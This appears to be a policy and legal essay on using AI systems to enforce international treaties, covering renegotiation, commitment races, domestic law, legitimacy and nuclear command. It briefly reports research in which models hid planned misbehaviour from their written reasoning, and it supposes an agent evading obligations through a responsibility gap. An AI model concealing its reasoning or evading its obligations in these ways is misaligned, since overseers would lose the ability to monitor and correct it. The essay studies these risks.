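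The panel in the table approves 90 per cent of requests that follow a genuine shock and 20 per cent of opportunistic ones. A less accurate panel would do worse, and panels may find it hardest to judge requests from secretive governments accurately. Helfer reviews studies of human rights treaties, which found that stable democracies usually explained which rights they were suspending and for how long. Governments that faced weak courts and little pressure from voters tended to omit these details and keep their emergencies going for years.

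*Treaty-Following AI* favours a tribunal partly because it could update its rulings, so that agents would not be tied to a text fixed at one point in time. The article warns that states might leave if the tribunal strayed too far from what they intended. It does not settle how agents should handle withdrawals or temporary exemptions. If an agent accepted its own government's word that the treaty no longer applied, a leader could release it from the treaty by declaring an emergency. Requiring a signed notice from the tribunal, or from both states, would be safer.

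### How a way out weakens the threat

Any chance to renegotiate changes how states behave before they use it. Suppose B gains 0.2 by breaking its promise. The enforcer then prepares sanctions that would leave B 0.24 worse off and, by disrupting trade, leave A 0.1 worse off. If B expects the sanctions to take effect, it keeps its promise.

But if A and B hold joint keys, they can cancel the sanctions and save 0.34 between them. To split that saving equally, B pays A 0.07, leaving each 0.17 better off than under sanctions. B still comes out 0.13 ahead by breaking its promise, so it does. To deter B, the sanctions would have to cost it at least 0.5, more than twice its gain from the breach. A could protect its reputation by refusing to cancel them, but B may doubt that A will hurt itself over a breach that has already happened.

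Economists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the parties would never both want to set aside its penalties after a breach. A penalty that transfers money comes closer to this than one that destroys property. If the penalty were 0.24 from B's deposit, paid directly to A, cancelling it would save the two states nothing overall, and A would have no reason to agree. If the penalty were the destruction of B's data centres, cancelling it would save them much more, so they would have more to bargain over.

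B may not need to break the treaty if it can threaten to leave lawfully. Helfer describes how the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, partly to press them to change, and later rejoined. When the World Trade Organization replaced GATT, the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the earlier agreement. Developing countries then had to accept a broad new package of obligations or lose the benefits of membership. As B grows stronger, it could use an exit clause in the same way, by offering to stay if A accepted 0.3 instead of 0.4.

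One partial remedy is to let the keyholders change future obligations but not penalties already due. Similarly, under ordinary treaty law, a state that withdraws remains responsible for its earlier violations, as Helfer (2010) explains in *Exiting Custom*. But this limit would also prevent the keyholders from cancelling a penalty triggered by a false alarm.

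## Would it entrench the terms of whoever was stronger at signing?

If state B can't use an exit clause to press for better terms as it grows stronger, it must keep to the terms it accepted while it was weak. This is partly the purpose of the deal. State A wants an enforcer because B will be stronger later, and a guarantee that adjusted to B's new strength would give A nothing it couldn't get without a guarantee.

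How much B gives up depends on how long the guarantee lasts. In the original example it covered one future period, and any share for A between 0.3 and 0.5 would avoid war. Suppose instead that the two states will divide a new prize worth 1 in each of n later periods, and that a war today would decide who gets all the prizes. A still has a 0.7 chance of winning today and only 0.3 afterwards, and a war still costs each side 0.1. If A takes all of today's prize and a share g of each later one, both states prefer peace to war today when

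0.7 − 0.4/n ≤ g ≤ 0.7 − 0.2/n.

| Later periods | Guaranteed share for A that avoids war | Share A could secure later by its own strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.66 to 0.68 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.692 to 0.696 | 0.30 |

The longer the deal runs, the closer A's share comes to 0.7, its chance of winning on the day it signs. With ten later periods, B gets between 3.2 and 3.4 in total, compared with 7.1 if A could not attack today.

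A shorter guarantee could also keep the peace, but it would have to be harsher on B. A could receive 0.93 in each of the first six later periods, after which the guarantee would lapse and B would set the terms. B would be poorer during those periods but would benefit from its own growth afterward.

### How states have escaped bad terms

In the nineteenth century, stronger states imposed "unequal treaties" on China and Japan. After the First Opium War, treaties of 1842 and 1843 gave Britain Hong Kong Island, limited most Chinese tariffs to around 5 per cent and exempted British subjects from the jurisdiction of Chinese courts. Other powers obtained similar privileges in China, and in Japan from 1858.

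Japan escaped by growing stronger. It rebuilt its army and legal system, and in 1894 Britain agreed to give up its courts there. Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. China recovered its tariffs around 1930, and Britain and the United States gave up their legal privileges there in 1943, when they needed China as an ally against Japan. The Ottoman Empire announced in 1914, while the European powers were at war with one another, that it would no longer honour similar treaties.

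A perfect enforcer would have closed all these routes. Japan would have gained nothing from its new strength unless Britain chose to be generous, and the Ottoman announcement would have triggered a penalty.

But defiance can also undo terms that were worth keeping. Germany defied the military limits of the Treaty of Versailles in 1935 and 1936, and Hitler used the army he built to conquer much of Europe. An enforcer that could have stopped him would also have held China to its 5 per cent tariff, since both treaties were clear and the losing side had signed each one.

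### How long an AI could hold the terms

Human institutions drift from their founders' aims as the founders die and their successors reinterpret the rules. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove these causes of drift. An institution could store its aims inside a trained AI system. Digital error correction would keep the stored system exact, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents.

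The system doing the daily work would still have to learn, and learning might change its aims. For important decisions, the institution could therefore start a fresh copy of the original system and brief it on the case. It could also brief several copies in different ways and have them discuss the answer, which would reduce the influence of any one briefing. If some line of thought kept changing the copies' aims, a sufficiently cautious institution could forbid it, and in the extreme case could halt progress in philosophy.

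Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue its aims for millions of years if most of the world's military and economic powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They don't claim that anyone is likely to do this. They assume that developers will learn to give an AI system the aims they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably.

The philosopher William MacAskill applies the argument to treaties in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He suggests that two countries could bind themselves indefinitely if each could verify that all the other's military and police AI was built to uphold the treaty. Such verification would require much better methods for understanding what a model will do. He thinks both sides might want some AI-enforced treaties, because war and economic conflict are wasteful, but that these treaties need not last for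 ever.

MacAskill also describes how a short commitment could become a very long one. A government secure for ten years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose that each term has a 95 per cent chance of lasting until the next one is in place. The arrangement then has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten terms. If every term is ten years, that is a century. If each term is twice as long as the one before, it is 10,230 years. The doubling is an assumption, and no government has managed anything like it. But if terms did lengthen this way, the decisive agreement could come early and seem temporary to the people who signed it.

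The DAO gives some reason to doubt that code would entrench the terms, since its users overrode code that was supposed to be final. But the override worked because most of them wanted it. B could not count on a similar override if A were content with the terms and held one of the two keys.

### Would small agreements become permanent?

Some supporters of an armed joint enforcer expect that once rivals have settled one dispute, they will see the benefit of settling others. If any division of power is acceptable to everyone, these supporters think, all the rivals will prefer to make it permanent rather than leave it open to challenge. On this view, a few limited deals could lead to a nearly complete settlement very quickly by the standards of ordinary diplomacy.

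Arms control has not followed this pattern. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of treaties from the 1960s onward, but the INF Treaty and New START have ended without replacements. Supporters can answer that those treaties had no enforcer. Still, as the earlier comparison of rigid and flexible deals showed, a government that is unsure how its interests will change has reason to keep some questions open. A state that expects to grow stronger has even more reason, unless its rival threatens to attack in the meantime. The ratchet seems more plausible for deals about weapons, where both sides save money by stopping a buildup, than for other deals.

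The same supporters warn that if AI systems were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders of the great powers could agree to keep one another in office, take what they wanted from everyone else and make the arrangement permanent.

Monarchs tried a version of this in 1820, when Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed at Troppau to act together against revolutions, by force if necessary. Austria crushed a revolution in Naples the following year, and in 1849 a Russian army helped Austria defeat the revolution in Hungary. Their partnership broke down in the Crimean War, when Austria sided diplomatically with Russia's enemies. Distrust between rulers has often given their subjects some protection, and subjects would lose that protection if an enforcer removed the distrust.

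### Racing to commit first

A state can also improve its terms by binding itself before the bargaining starts. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver must swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

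Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The Commitment Races problem* that advanced AI systems could make commitments too early, before thinking enough about what could go wrong, because each would gain by committing before the other. He imagined two systems that both resolve to punish bullies severely but use different formulas for a fair split. A demand that one considers reasonable looks like bullying to the other, and when they meet they are locked into war.

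*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni 2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives a simpler case. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 0.6 of some resource, but neither can immediately see what the other has done. Suppose that war follows if both lock in, and leaves each side with 0.1. If A waits, it expects B to lock in first and leave it 0.4. If A locks in now, it gets 0.6 if it is first and 0.1 if B has already locked in. A therefore expects to do better by locking in if it thinks the chance that B has already done so is below 40 per cent. B can make the same calculation, so both may lock in even though each thinks war is the less likely outcome.

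How much this matters for states is uncertain. Kokotajlo said he held his claims weakly and was not sure the problem was a big one. Governments have reputations to protect and few ways today to bind themselves irrevocably, but treaty-following agents and automated weapons could give them more ways to do so.

Several remedies might help:

- An enforcer could refuse any commitment that both states had not signed. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls commitments of this type multilateral, and legal contracts are the usual example. Neither state could then use the enforcer to get ahead, though it could still bind itself with its own laws or weapons.
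- A compulsory delay could separate announcing a commitment from making it binding. Each state would see the other's announcement and could withdraw its own. The delay might start a new race over who gets to decide last.
- Both sides could build in renegotiation. Their systems would make the same demands as before, but if these clashed, each would propose a less destructive outcome and accept it if the proposals matched. In the 60 per cent case, they could each take 0.4, as if each had given in to the other, instead of fighting for 0.1.
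- A state could adopt a "surrogate goal". A might come to treat a threat against some worthless satellite as seriously as a threat against a city. B could then threaten the satellite and expect the same concessions, and if bargaining failed, A would lose only a satellite.

Renegotiation and surrogate goals are examples of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever they were going to demand. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair. But a state that expects failed bargaining to do it little harm may demand more, so its rival may refuse to take part. Surrogate goals may also work only if a state adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment. Working out whether a safe improvement exists can itself be computationally hard (Sauerberg 2025, *Promises Made, Promises Kept*).

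*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) recommends keeping people in control where the stakes are highest and designing commitments that the parties can renegotiate, but acknowledges that rivals may believe a commitment only if no human can intervene. A human override also doesn't always work. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both crew members, although its operators had a minute to stop it.

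### Treaties made under threat

A weak state gets some protection from being unable to make believable promises. A stronger state gains little by forcing it to promise never to build a certain weapon if everyone knows it will build the weapon later anyway. Once the weak state can bind itself permanently, the promise is worth having, and the stronger state may use threats to get it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of ransomware, which becomes more profitable if the hacker can guarantee to restore the victim's files after payment. AI-controlled weapons could make a state's threats more believable in the same way, even threats with complicated demands attached.

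*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a similar problem between individuals. A person who uses an AI assistant to commit to a position can leave someone else with fewer options, and rival assistants might enter an "arms race" over the commitments they can make.

International law has a rule against the most extreme case, in which the stronger state imposes a treaty by force. Before the First World War, such a treaty was generally valid. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. The Convention does not apply to treaties made before it took effect, so it did not itself cancel the unequal treaties.

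At the conference that drafted the Convention, a group of developing countries wanted Article 52 to cover economic and political pressure as well. Western governments objected, and the conference settled for a separate statement, the United Nations' *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*, which condemns such pressure but does not void the resulting treaties. If A told B to accept an enforcer or lose its supply of AI chips, B would probably have no remedy under Article 52.

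A threat of force is hard to prove, too. When Britain took Iceland to the International Court of Justice over fishing rights in the 1970s, Iceland pointed out that the Royal Navy had been using force to oppose its fishing limits before the two countries made their 1961 agreement. The Court accepted that a treaty made under the threat of force is void, but said it could not consider such a serious charge without evidence.

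Article 52 is a problem for the worked example. B accepts a share of about a third only because A would otherwise attack, and the Charter does not allow A to attack a neighbour merely for growing. The treaty that prevents the war may therefore be void if A makes the threat openly during the negotiations, and B knows of the danger even if A says nothing. If an enforcer let B plead coercion later, B could escape the treaty just when A needed the guarantee. If the enforcer ignored the plea, it would be enforcing treaties that the law does not recognise.

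### Modest terms that hold

A weaker state may still knowingly choose a deal like this. Suppose a rival promises it an equal share, 0.5, but has only a 40 per cent chance of keeping its word, and the weaker state gets 0.1 if the rival breaks it. The promise is worth 0.26 on average. A guaranteed 0.35 is better, even though it is openly unequal.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the largest real bargain of this kind. It permits the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to have them, and forbids all other members to acquire them. In return, the five promised to help with peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The terms reflect the balance of power when they were negotiated, and any of the five can block an amendment. India refused to join and still calls the treaty discriminatory.

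But most countries did join, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. Many had good reason to, because a country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours have none either, and inspectors can check that they don't. South Africa gave up a small arsenal before joining in 1991.

Many of the members without weapons have since lost patience with the five. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a new treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. An automated enforcer might have made this grievance worse. It could have detected a secret enrichment plant and punished the country that built it, but it would have struggled to decide whether the United States or Russia was negotiating in good faith. The weaker members' duties would have become strict while the strongest members' duties stayed vague. A weaker state offered an enforcer would therefore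 have reason to check whether its rival's promises are as easy to measure as its own.

The argument for modest terms also depends on who accepts them. A government can reasonably decide that a secure third is better than a war. That decision is harder to justify on behalf of people who will live under the terms a century later, or citizens who had no say in choosing the government.

### States outside the deal

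Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* provides that a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent, but a treaty can still harm that state. If the United States and China put locks on all the AI chips they made, a country that bought the chips would be restricted by rules it had never agreed to.

The parties may even be dividing the outsider's own territory. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union secretly agreed to split Poland and much of eastern Europe between them, and within weeks both had invaded Poland. Germany broke the pact by attacking the Soviet Union in 1941. Such a treaty would be void under modern law, but an enforcer built to serve only the two parties might have kept it in force. States building an enforcer could guard against this by forbidding it to apply any terms that dispose of another country's territory, and by letting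 that country bring a complaint.

Outsiders would also gain if the deal prevented a war between great powers, since such a war would harm them too. But they could threaten the deal by growing stronger. The United States worried about this with China, which was not bound by the INF Treaty, and two states that had disarmed under an enforcer would have more to fear from a third that had not. They might respond by forcing it to join. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that an institution built to last would watch outsiders closely enough to stop them from developing weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution of similar strength. A treaty between two states could therefore end up governing countries that neither had consulted.

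## Could a state lawfully and legitimately hand enforcement to an AI?

A government that signs a treaty also binds citizens who oppose it and voters not yet born. How far it binds them depends on what the enforcer takes over. Political scientists call the control a state gives up in such agreements a sovereignty cost. *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) quotes Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who describe costs that range, in increasing severity, from disliking the outcome of a particular case to losing authority over a whole area of policy to losing some of the state's basic independence. Bradley and Kelley add that the term can mislead, because making binding agreements is one of a sovereign state's powers.

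An AI enforcer could take away a state's control over the rule, over the judgment of whether the state has kept it, and over the use of force.

| Arrangement | Who can change the rule | Who judges compliance | Who uses force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary arms treaty | The states, by agreement | Each state for itself | Each state |
| European Union | Often a majority of members | A common court | Each state |
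| Treaty-following AI | The states, by agreement | Each state's agents, perhaps under a tribunal | Each state, unless its agents refuse |
| Joint enforcer with chip locks | The states, with joint keys | The enforcer | Each state, with the chips the enforcer allows |
| Armed joint enforcer | The states, with joint keys | The enforcer | The enforcer |

Bradley and Kelley argue that these costs rise when the outside body is more independent and harder to leave. They are especially high in security matters, such as letting foreign officials command national troops. States usually keep some informal control by withholding money or soldiers, as the United States did in the 1990s when it refused to pay its UN dues until the organisation reformed. Occasionally states give up this control on purpose. Iran and the United States set aside money in advance for the tribunal that settles claims between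 them, so that it could work as independently as possible. States would give up much more control to a joint enforcer that held its own keys and weapons.

### What American law would allow

A US president normally needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty. Presidents have also made major agreements with the approval of simple majorities in both houses of Congress, but opponents would probably challenge that route for an agreement that gave away control of weapons.

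The enforcer's rulings might have no force in American courts, even under a ratified treaty. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had not told 51 Mexican prisoners of their right to contact their consulate, and that they were entitled to a review of their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply, but in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008) the U.S. Supreme Court held that neither the international judgment nor the president's order was binding law in Texas. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51 prisoners, for murder that August.

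The UN Charter commits each member to comply with the International Court of Justice's decisions, but a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court read this as a promise that the government would act later. The Charter's only remedy for noncompliance is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The majority reasoned that automatic enforcement by judges would take away an "option of noncompliance" that the president and the Senate knew they were keeping. Only Congress could turn the promise into domestic law.

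A treaty enforcer is meant to remove that option. The ruling doesn't forbid this, since the Court also said states can agree to abide by an international decision if the agreement is consistent with the Constitution. But the treaty would have to make clear that the enforcer's rulings had effect in domestic law, or Congress would have to pass a law giving them that effect. A chip lock could work without a court order, but a company whose chips were locked could sue, and a judge would have to decide whether anyone had lawfully authorised it.

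Courts are also wary of letting outside bodies make American law. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, member states meet to decide how much of the pesticide methyl bromide each may keep using after the phase-out. An environmental group argued that an American regulation broke those decisions. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the decisions were not law that American courts could enforce. The court warned that the opposite reading would raise "serious constitutional questions", in a passage reproduced in *Delegation to International Treaty Organizations*, and treated the arrangement as a continuing political commitment. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012) defends delegation, arguing that the parties could not have reached the protocol without it.

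The warning rests partly on the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to someone else. The Supreme Court has usually allowed such delegations as long as Congress gives the recipient a principle to follow. An enforcer that applied a number written into the treaty would be less open to challenge than one that interpreted a vague clause, because it would have less law to make. Bradley and Kelley similarly observe that precise terms may indicate a low level of delegation.

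The power to use force would be the hardest to transfer. The U.S. Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief and requires that properly appointed officers exercise significant federal authority, and a treaty cannot override the Constitution. An AI system that fired American weapons without the president's approval would probably need a constitutional amendment. A system that could only decline to act would raise fewer problems, though a president might still object that it interfered with command of the military.

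### Can one Congress bind the next?

Congress can pass a later law that overrides a treaty at home, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to stop President Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan. An American promise never to switch off an AI enforcer would therefore be weak under domestic law.

Governments can still make it expensive for their successors to change course. In the 1980s federal regulators promised favourable accounting treatment to investors who took over failing savings banks, and in 1989 Congress changed the rules. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that Congress could do this but that the government owed damages for breaking its contracts. This resembles the escrow proposal. Such a commitment is more readily accepted in American law than one that removes the power to legislate.

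Some lawful acts are also irreversible in practice. The United States handed over the Panama Canal in 1999 under a treaty signed 22 years earlier, and Congress could not take it back by a vote. A government could transfer chips or money to an enforcer abroad in the same way. But the enforcer would keep making judgments that bound that government, whereas Panama gained no authority over later American decisions.

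### How far Europe has gone

The European Union is the strongest example of states giving a common court the power to judge them. Its Court of Justice held in 1964 that European law prevails over conflicting national law, and national judges apply European law in ordinary cases. The Court can also fine governments. In October 2021 it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for failing to suspend a disciplinary body for judges. Poland did not pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland.

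National courts have not entirely given up the final say. In 2018 the European Court of Justice approved the European Central Bank's programme of large-scale government bond purchases. In May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that this judgment exceeded the European court's powers. It said Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part unless the European Central Bank showed within three months that the programme was proportionate. The European Central Bank supplied documents that satisfied the German government and parliament. The European Commission began legal action against Germany in 2021 and dropped it later that year after Germany gave assurances that it accepted the primacy of European law.

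Both sides could claim victory because neither insisted on settling the question. An automatic enforcer might have cut Germany's funds on the day of the ruling and turned a dispute between judges into a crisis. It would also have made it harder for other national courts to follow Germany's example, as Poland's constitutional tribunal did in a more hostile ruling in 2021.

EU members have shared control over rules and judgments, but each still commands its own army. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 2009 that the German parliament's power to approve military deployments abroad could not pass to the EU. Members can also leave, as Britain did in 2020. The EU therefore shows that democracies that are allies and trade heavily with one another can accept a common judge for decades. It is much weaker evidence that they could accept an armed enforcer or one they could not leave.

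### How China carries out its treaties

China's government would face fewer legal obstacles. The Standing Committee of the national legislature, the National People's Congress, ratifies important treaties. The constitution doesn't say how a treaty ranks against ordinary law, and the government often carries out treaties by amending laws or issuing regulations. A 2023 law on foreign relations requires the state to carry out its treaties but says that doing so must not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests. The government could cite that exception against almost any ruling by an enforcer.

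Few people in China could hold the leadership to a treaty it wanted to break. The legislature follows the Communist Party, whose leader also chairs the commission that commands the armed forces. Courts do not hear challenges to acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. China has often changed its trade rules after losing cases at the World Trade Organization, but in 2016 it declared a tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea null and void.

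The leadership may also struggle to make local officials comply. During a national campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. Provinces that benefit from data centres might hide treaty breaches in the same way, so an enforcer that measured the data centres directly could help Beijing as well as Washington.

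State B has no domestic checks, so no court or opposition party there would defend A's 0.4. This makes an outside enforcer more valuable to state A, but it also means that B's leaders could accept the enforcer without asking the people it would bind.

### Who answers for what an agent does

If an AI agent breaks a treaty, the state that deployed it might claim that no official ordered the breach. *Treaty-Following AI* calls this a responsibility gap. States must already take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not harm other states, but an agent could break a treaty without causing such harm. A clever agent might exploit the gap by reasoning that it is not bound because it is neither a party to the treaty nor a state official.

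Maas and Olasunkanmi consider four remedies. States could negotiate a new liability treaty for AI, which would be slow. They could make agents legal persons under international law, but this would separate the agent from the state the treaty is supposed to bind. They could make agents legal persons under domestic law and designate them as state bodies. Or they could treat agents as having no legal personality and attribute the agents' conduct to the state.

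Maas and Olasunkanmi prefer the last option. It relies on articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, which courts widely treat as a statement of customary law. Under these articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, even when they exceed their instructions, for the conduct of others who act under its direction or control, and for conduct that it adopts as its own. A state's AI agent would normally meet at least one of these tests, because it depends on the state for computing power and instructions, and the state can switch it off.

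One difficulty is that, under the commission's commentary, an act of state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that "some" requires little, and that people meet the requirement by deploying and instructing the AI agents. They acknowledge that others read the current law differently, and suggest that the treaty should make each state responsible for its agents.

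Their solution suits treaty-following AI much better than a joint enforcer. Responsibility depends on control, and the designers of a joint enforcer would try to ensure that no single state controlled it. If it wrongly locked B's chips and a hospital system failed, B would struggle to claim compensation from A, which could say that it had not given the order. The treaty would need to specify who pays, perhaps from a fund to which both states had contributed.

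### Consent that outlasts the voters

A lawful treaty might still lack legitimacy if the people subject to it have no good reason to accept its authority. The usual argument is that they consented through their representatives, but every year fewer of them are people who could vote when the treaty was signed. If a country's voters are spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 78, a third of those voting 20 years after signature were too young to vote at the time, and after 60 years all of them were.

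Thomas Jefferson raised this objection in 1789, when he argued that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, his estimate of the length of a generation. Few countries have followed his advice. People generally accept old constitutions and repay old debts, partly because doing so provides stability and partly because they can amend a constitution or renegotiate a debt. An enforcer with joint keys removes part of that justification, because B's voters would need A's permission to change anything, even if they were unanimous.

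Refusing the deal would also bind later generations. If the alternative is the war in the worked example, people not yet born would inherit the destruction without having voted for it. This is a good reason to let a government commit its successors for as long as the danger lasts, though not for ever. Regular renewal would make the enforcer more legitimate, but the earlier comparison of treaty terms showed that B could wait for the renewal date and refuse, so no arrangement can give A complete security and also leave B's future voters a free choice.

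Consent also counts for less when the government giving it is not accountable to its citizens, and least of all when its leaders use the enforcer to keep themselves in power.

### Reasons from a model

Accountability normally requires that someone give reasons for a decision, that the losing side can challenge them, and that someone can correct mistakes. A language model can easily produce reasons, but Deeks and Hollis found that they may not be the ones that led to its answer. *Treaty-Following AI* cites research in which developers penalised models for planning misbehaviour in their written reasoning, and the models learned to hide the plans instead. Future models might do most of their reasoning in numbers that no person can read.

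The article considers whether an agent must be explainable or only predictable. If predictability is enough, the parties would test the agent on many cases until they were satisfied with its answers, without knowing how it reached them. Supporters can point out that nobody can read a human judge's mind either. The article counters that human judges probably share the concepts of the people who wrote the law, while a model might not. The model could then agree with human judges on every test and still diverge from them on an unfamiliar case.

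Predictability may be enough for counting launchers, but it is a poor basis for a severe penalty, because a government that has lost its computing power will want to know which fact or clause to dispute. A human tribunal could partly solve this by checking whether the evidence and the treaty text support the enforcer's decision, however the model reached it. Appeal courts already review written judgments in much the same way. But the tribunal would need access to the evidence, including secrets that neither state wanted to share, and enough skill to detect a persuasive but bad argument.

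### What the public accepts

Surveys on AI in public roles give mixed results. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain published a survey asking 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. In Europe, 51 per cent were in favour, as were 75 per cent of Chinese respondents, while 60 per cent of Americans were opposed. With roughly 250 people per country, the national figures could easily be off by six percentage points, and some respondents may have been expressing a low opinion of politicians.

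Evidence on courts is similarly divided. Theo Araujo and colleagues gave 958 people in the Netherlands scenarios about decisions in the media, health care and justice. Participants worried about the risks of automated decisions in general, but often rated a specific AI decision as highly as a human expert's, or higher. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found in two experiments that people considered human judges fairer than AI ones. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision people could understand, which suggests an AI enforcer's procedures would affect how fair people considered it.

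People are more hostile to machines that kill. In an Ipsos survey of about 19,000 adults in 28 countries, published in 2021, 61 per cent opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 21 per cent supported them. But in experiments published in 2016, Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to develop such weapons if other countries were doing so, and more willing to use them to protect American troops.

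None of these studies covered treaty enforcement. The closest comparisons suggest different conclusions, because an enforcer would resemble a judge in some cases and a weapon in others. The studies also do not show whether people would keep supporting an enforcer after it ruled against their own country.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China, the two governments most likely to build an enforcer, have already taken a position on one part of the question. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it did not define human control or provide for inspections. Biden left office two months later. In December 2024, the US passed a defence law making it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle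 that humans must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders, though Congress can change that policy at any time.

An armed enforcer that took over both countries' nuclear weapons and could fire them would directly contradict the statement, as would a fully automatic version of the Soviet Perimeter system.

A treaty-following agent that could refuse to transmit a launch order is a harder case. No weapon would fire without a human decision, which satisfies the American policy. But a president whose launch order the agent refused to transmit could reasonably say that humans no longer had control. If the agent wrongly judged a lawful retaliation to be a breach, it would also weaken the threat that deters an attack.

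Chip locks, sanctions and automated strikes with conventional weapons all fall outside the statement. But a conventional strike could still cause a nuclear crisis. If an AI enforcer bombed a nuclear power's data centres, a human would decide whether to respond with nuclear weapons, but might have only minutes to do so.
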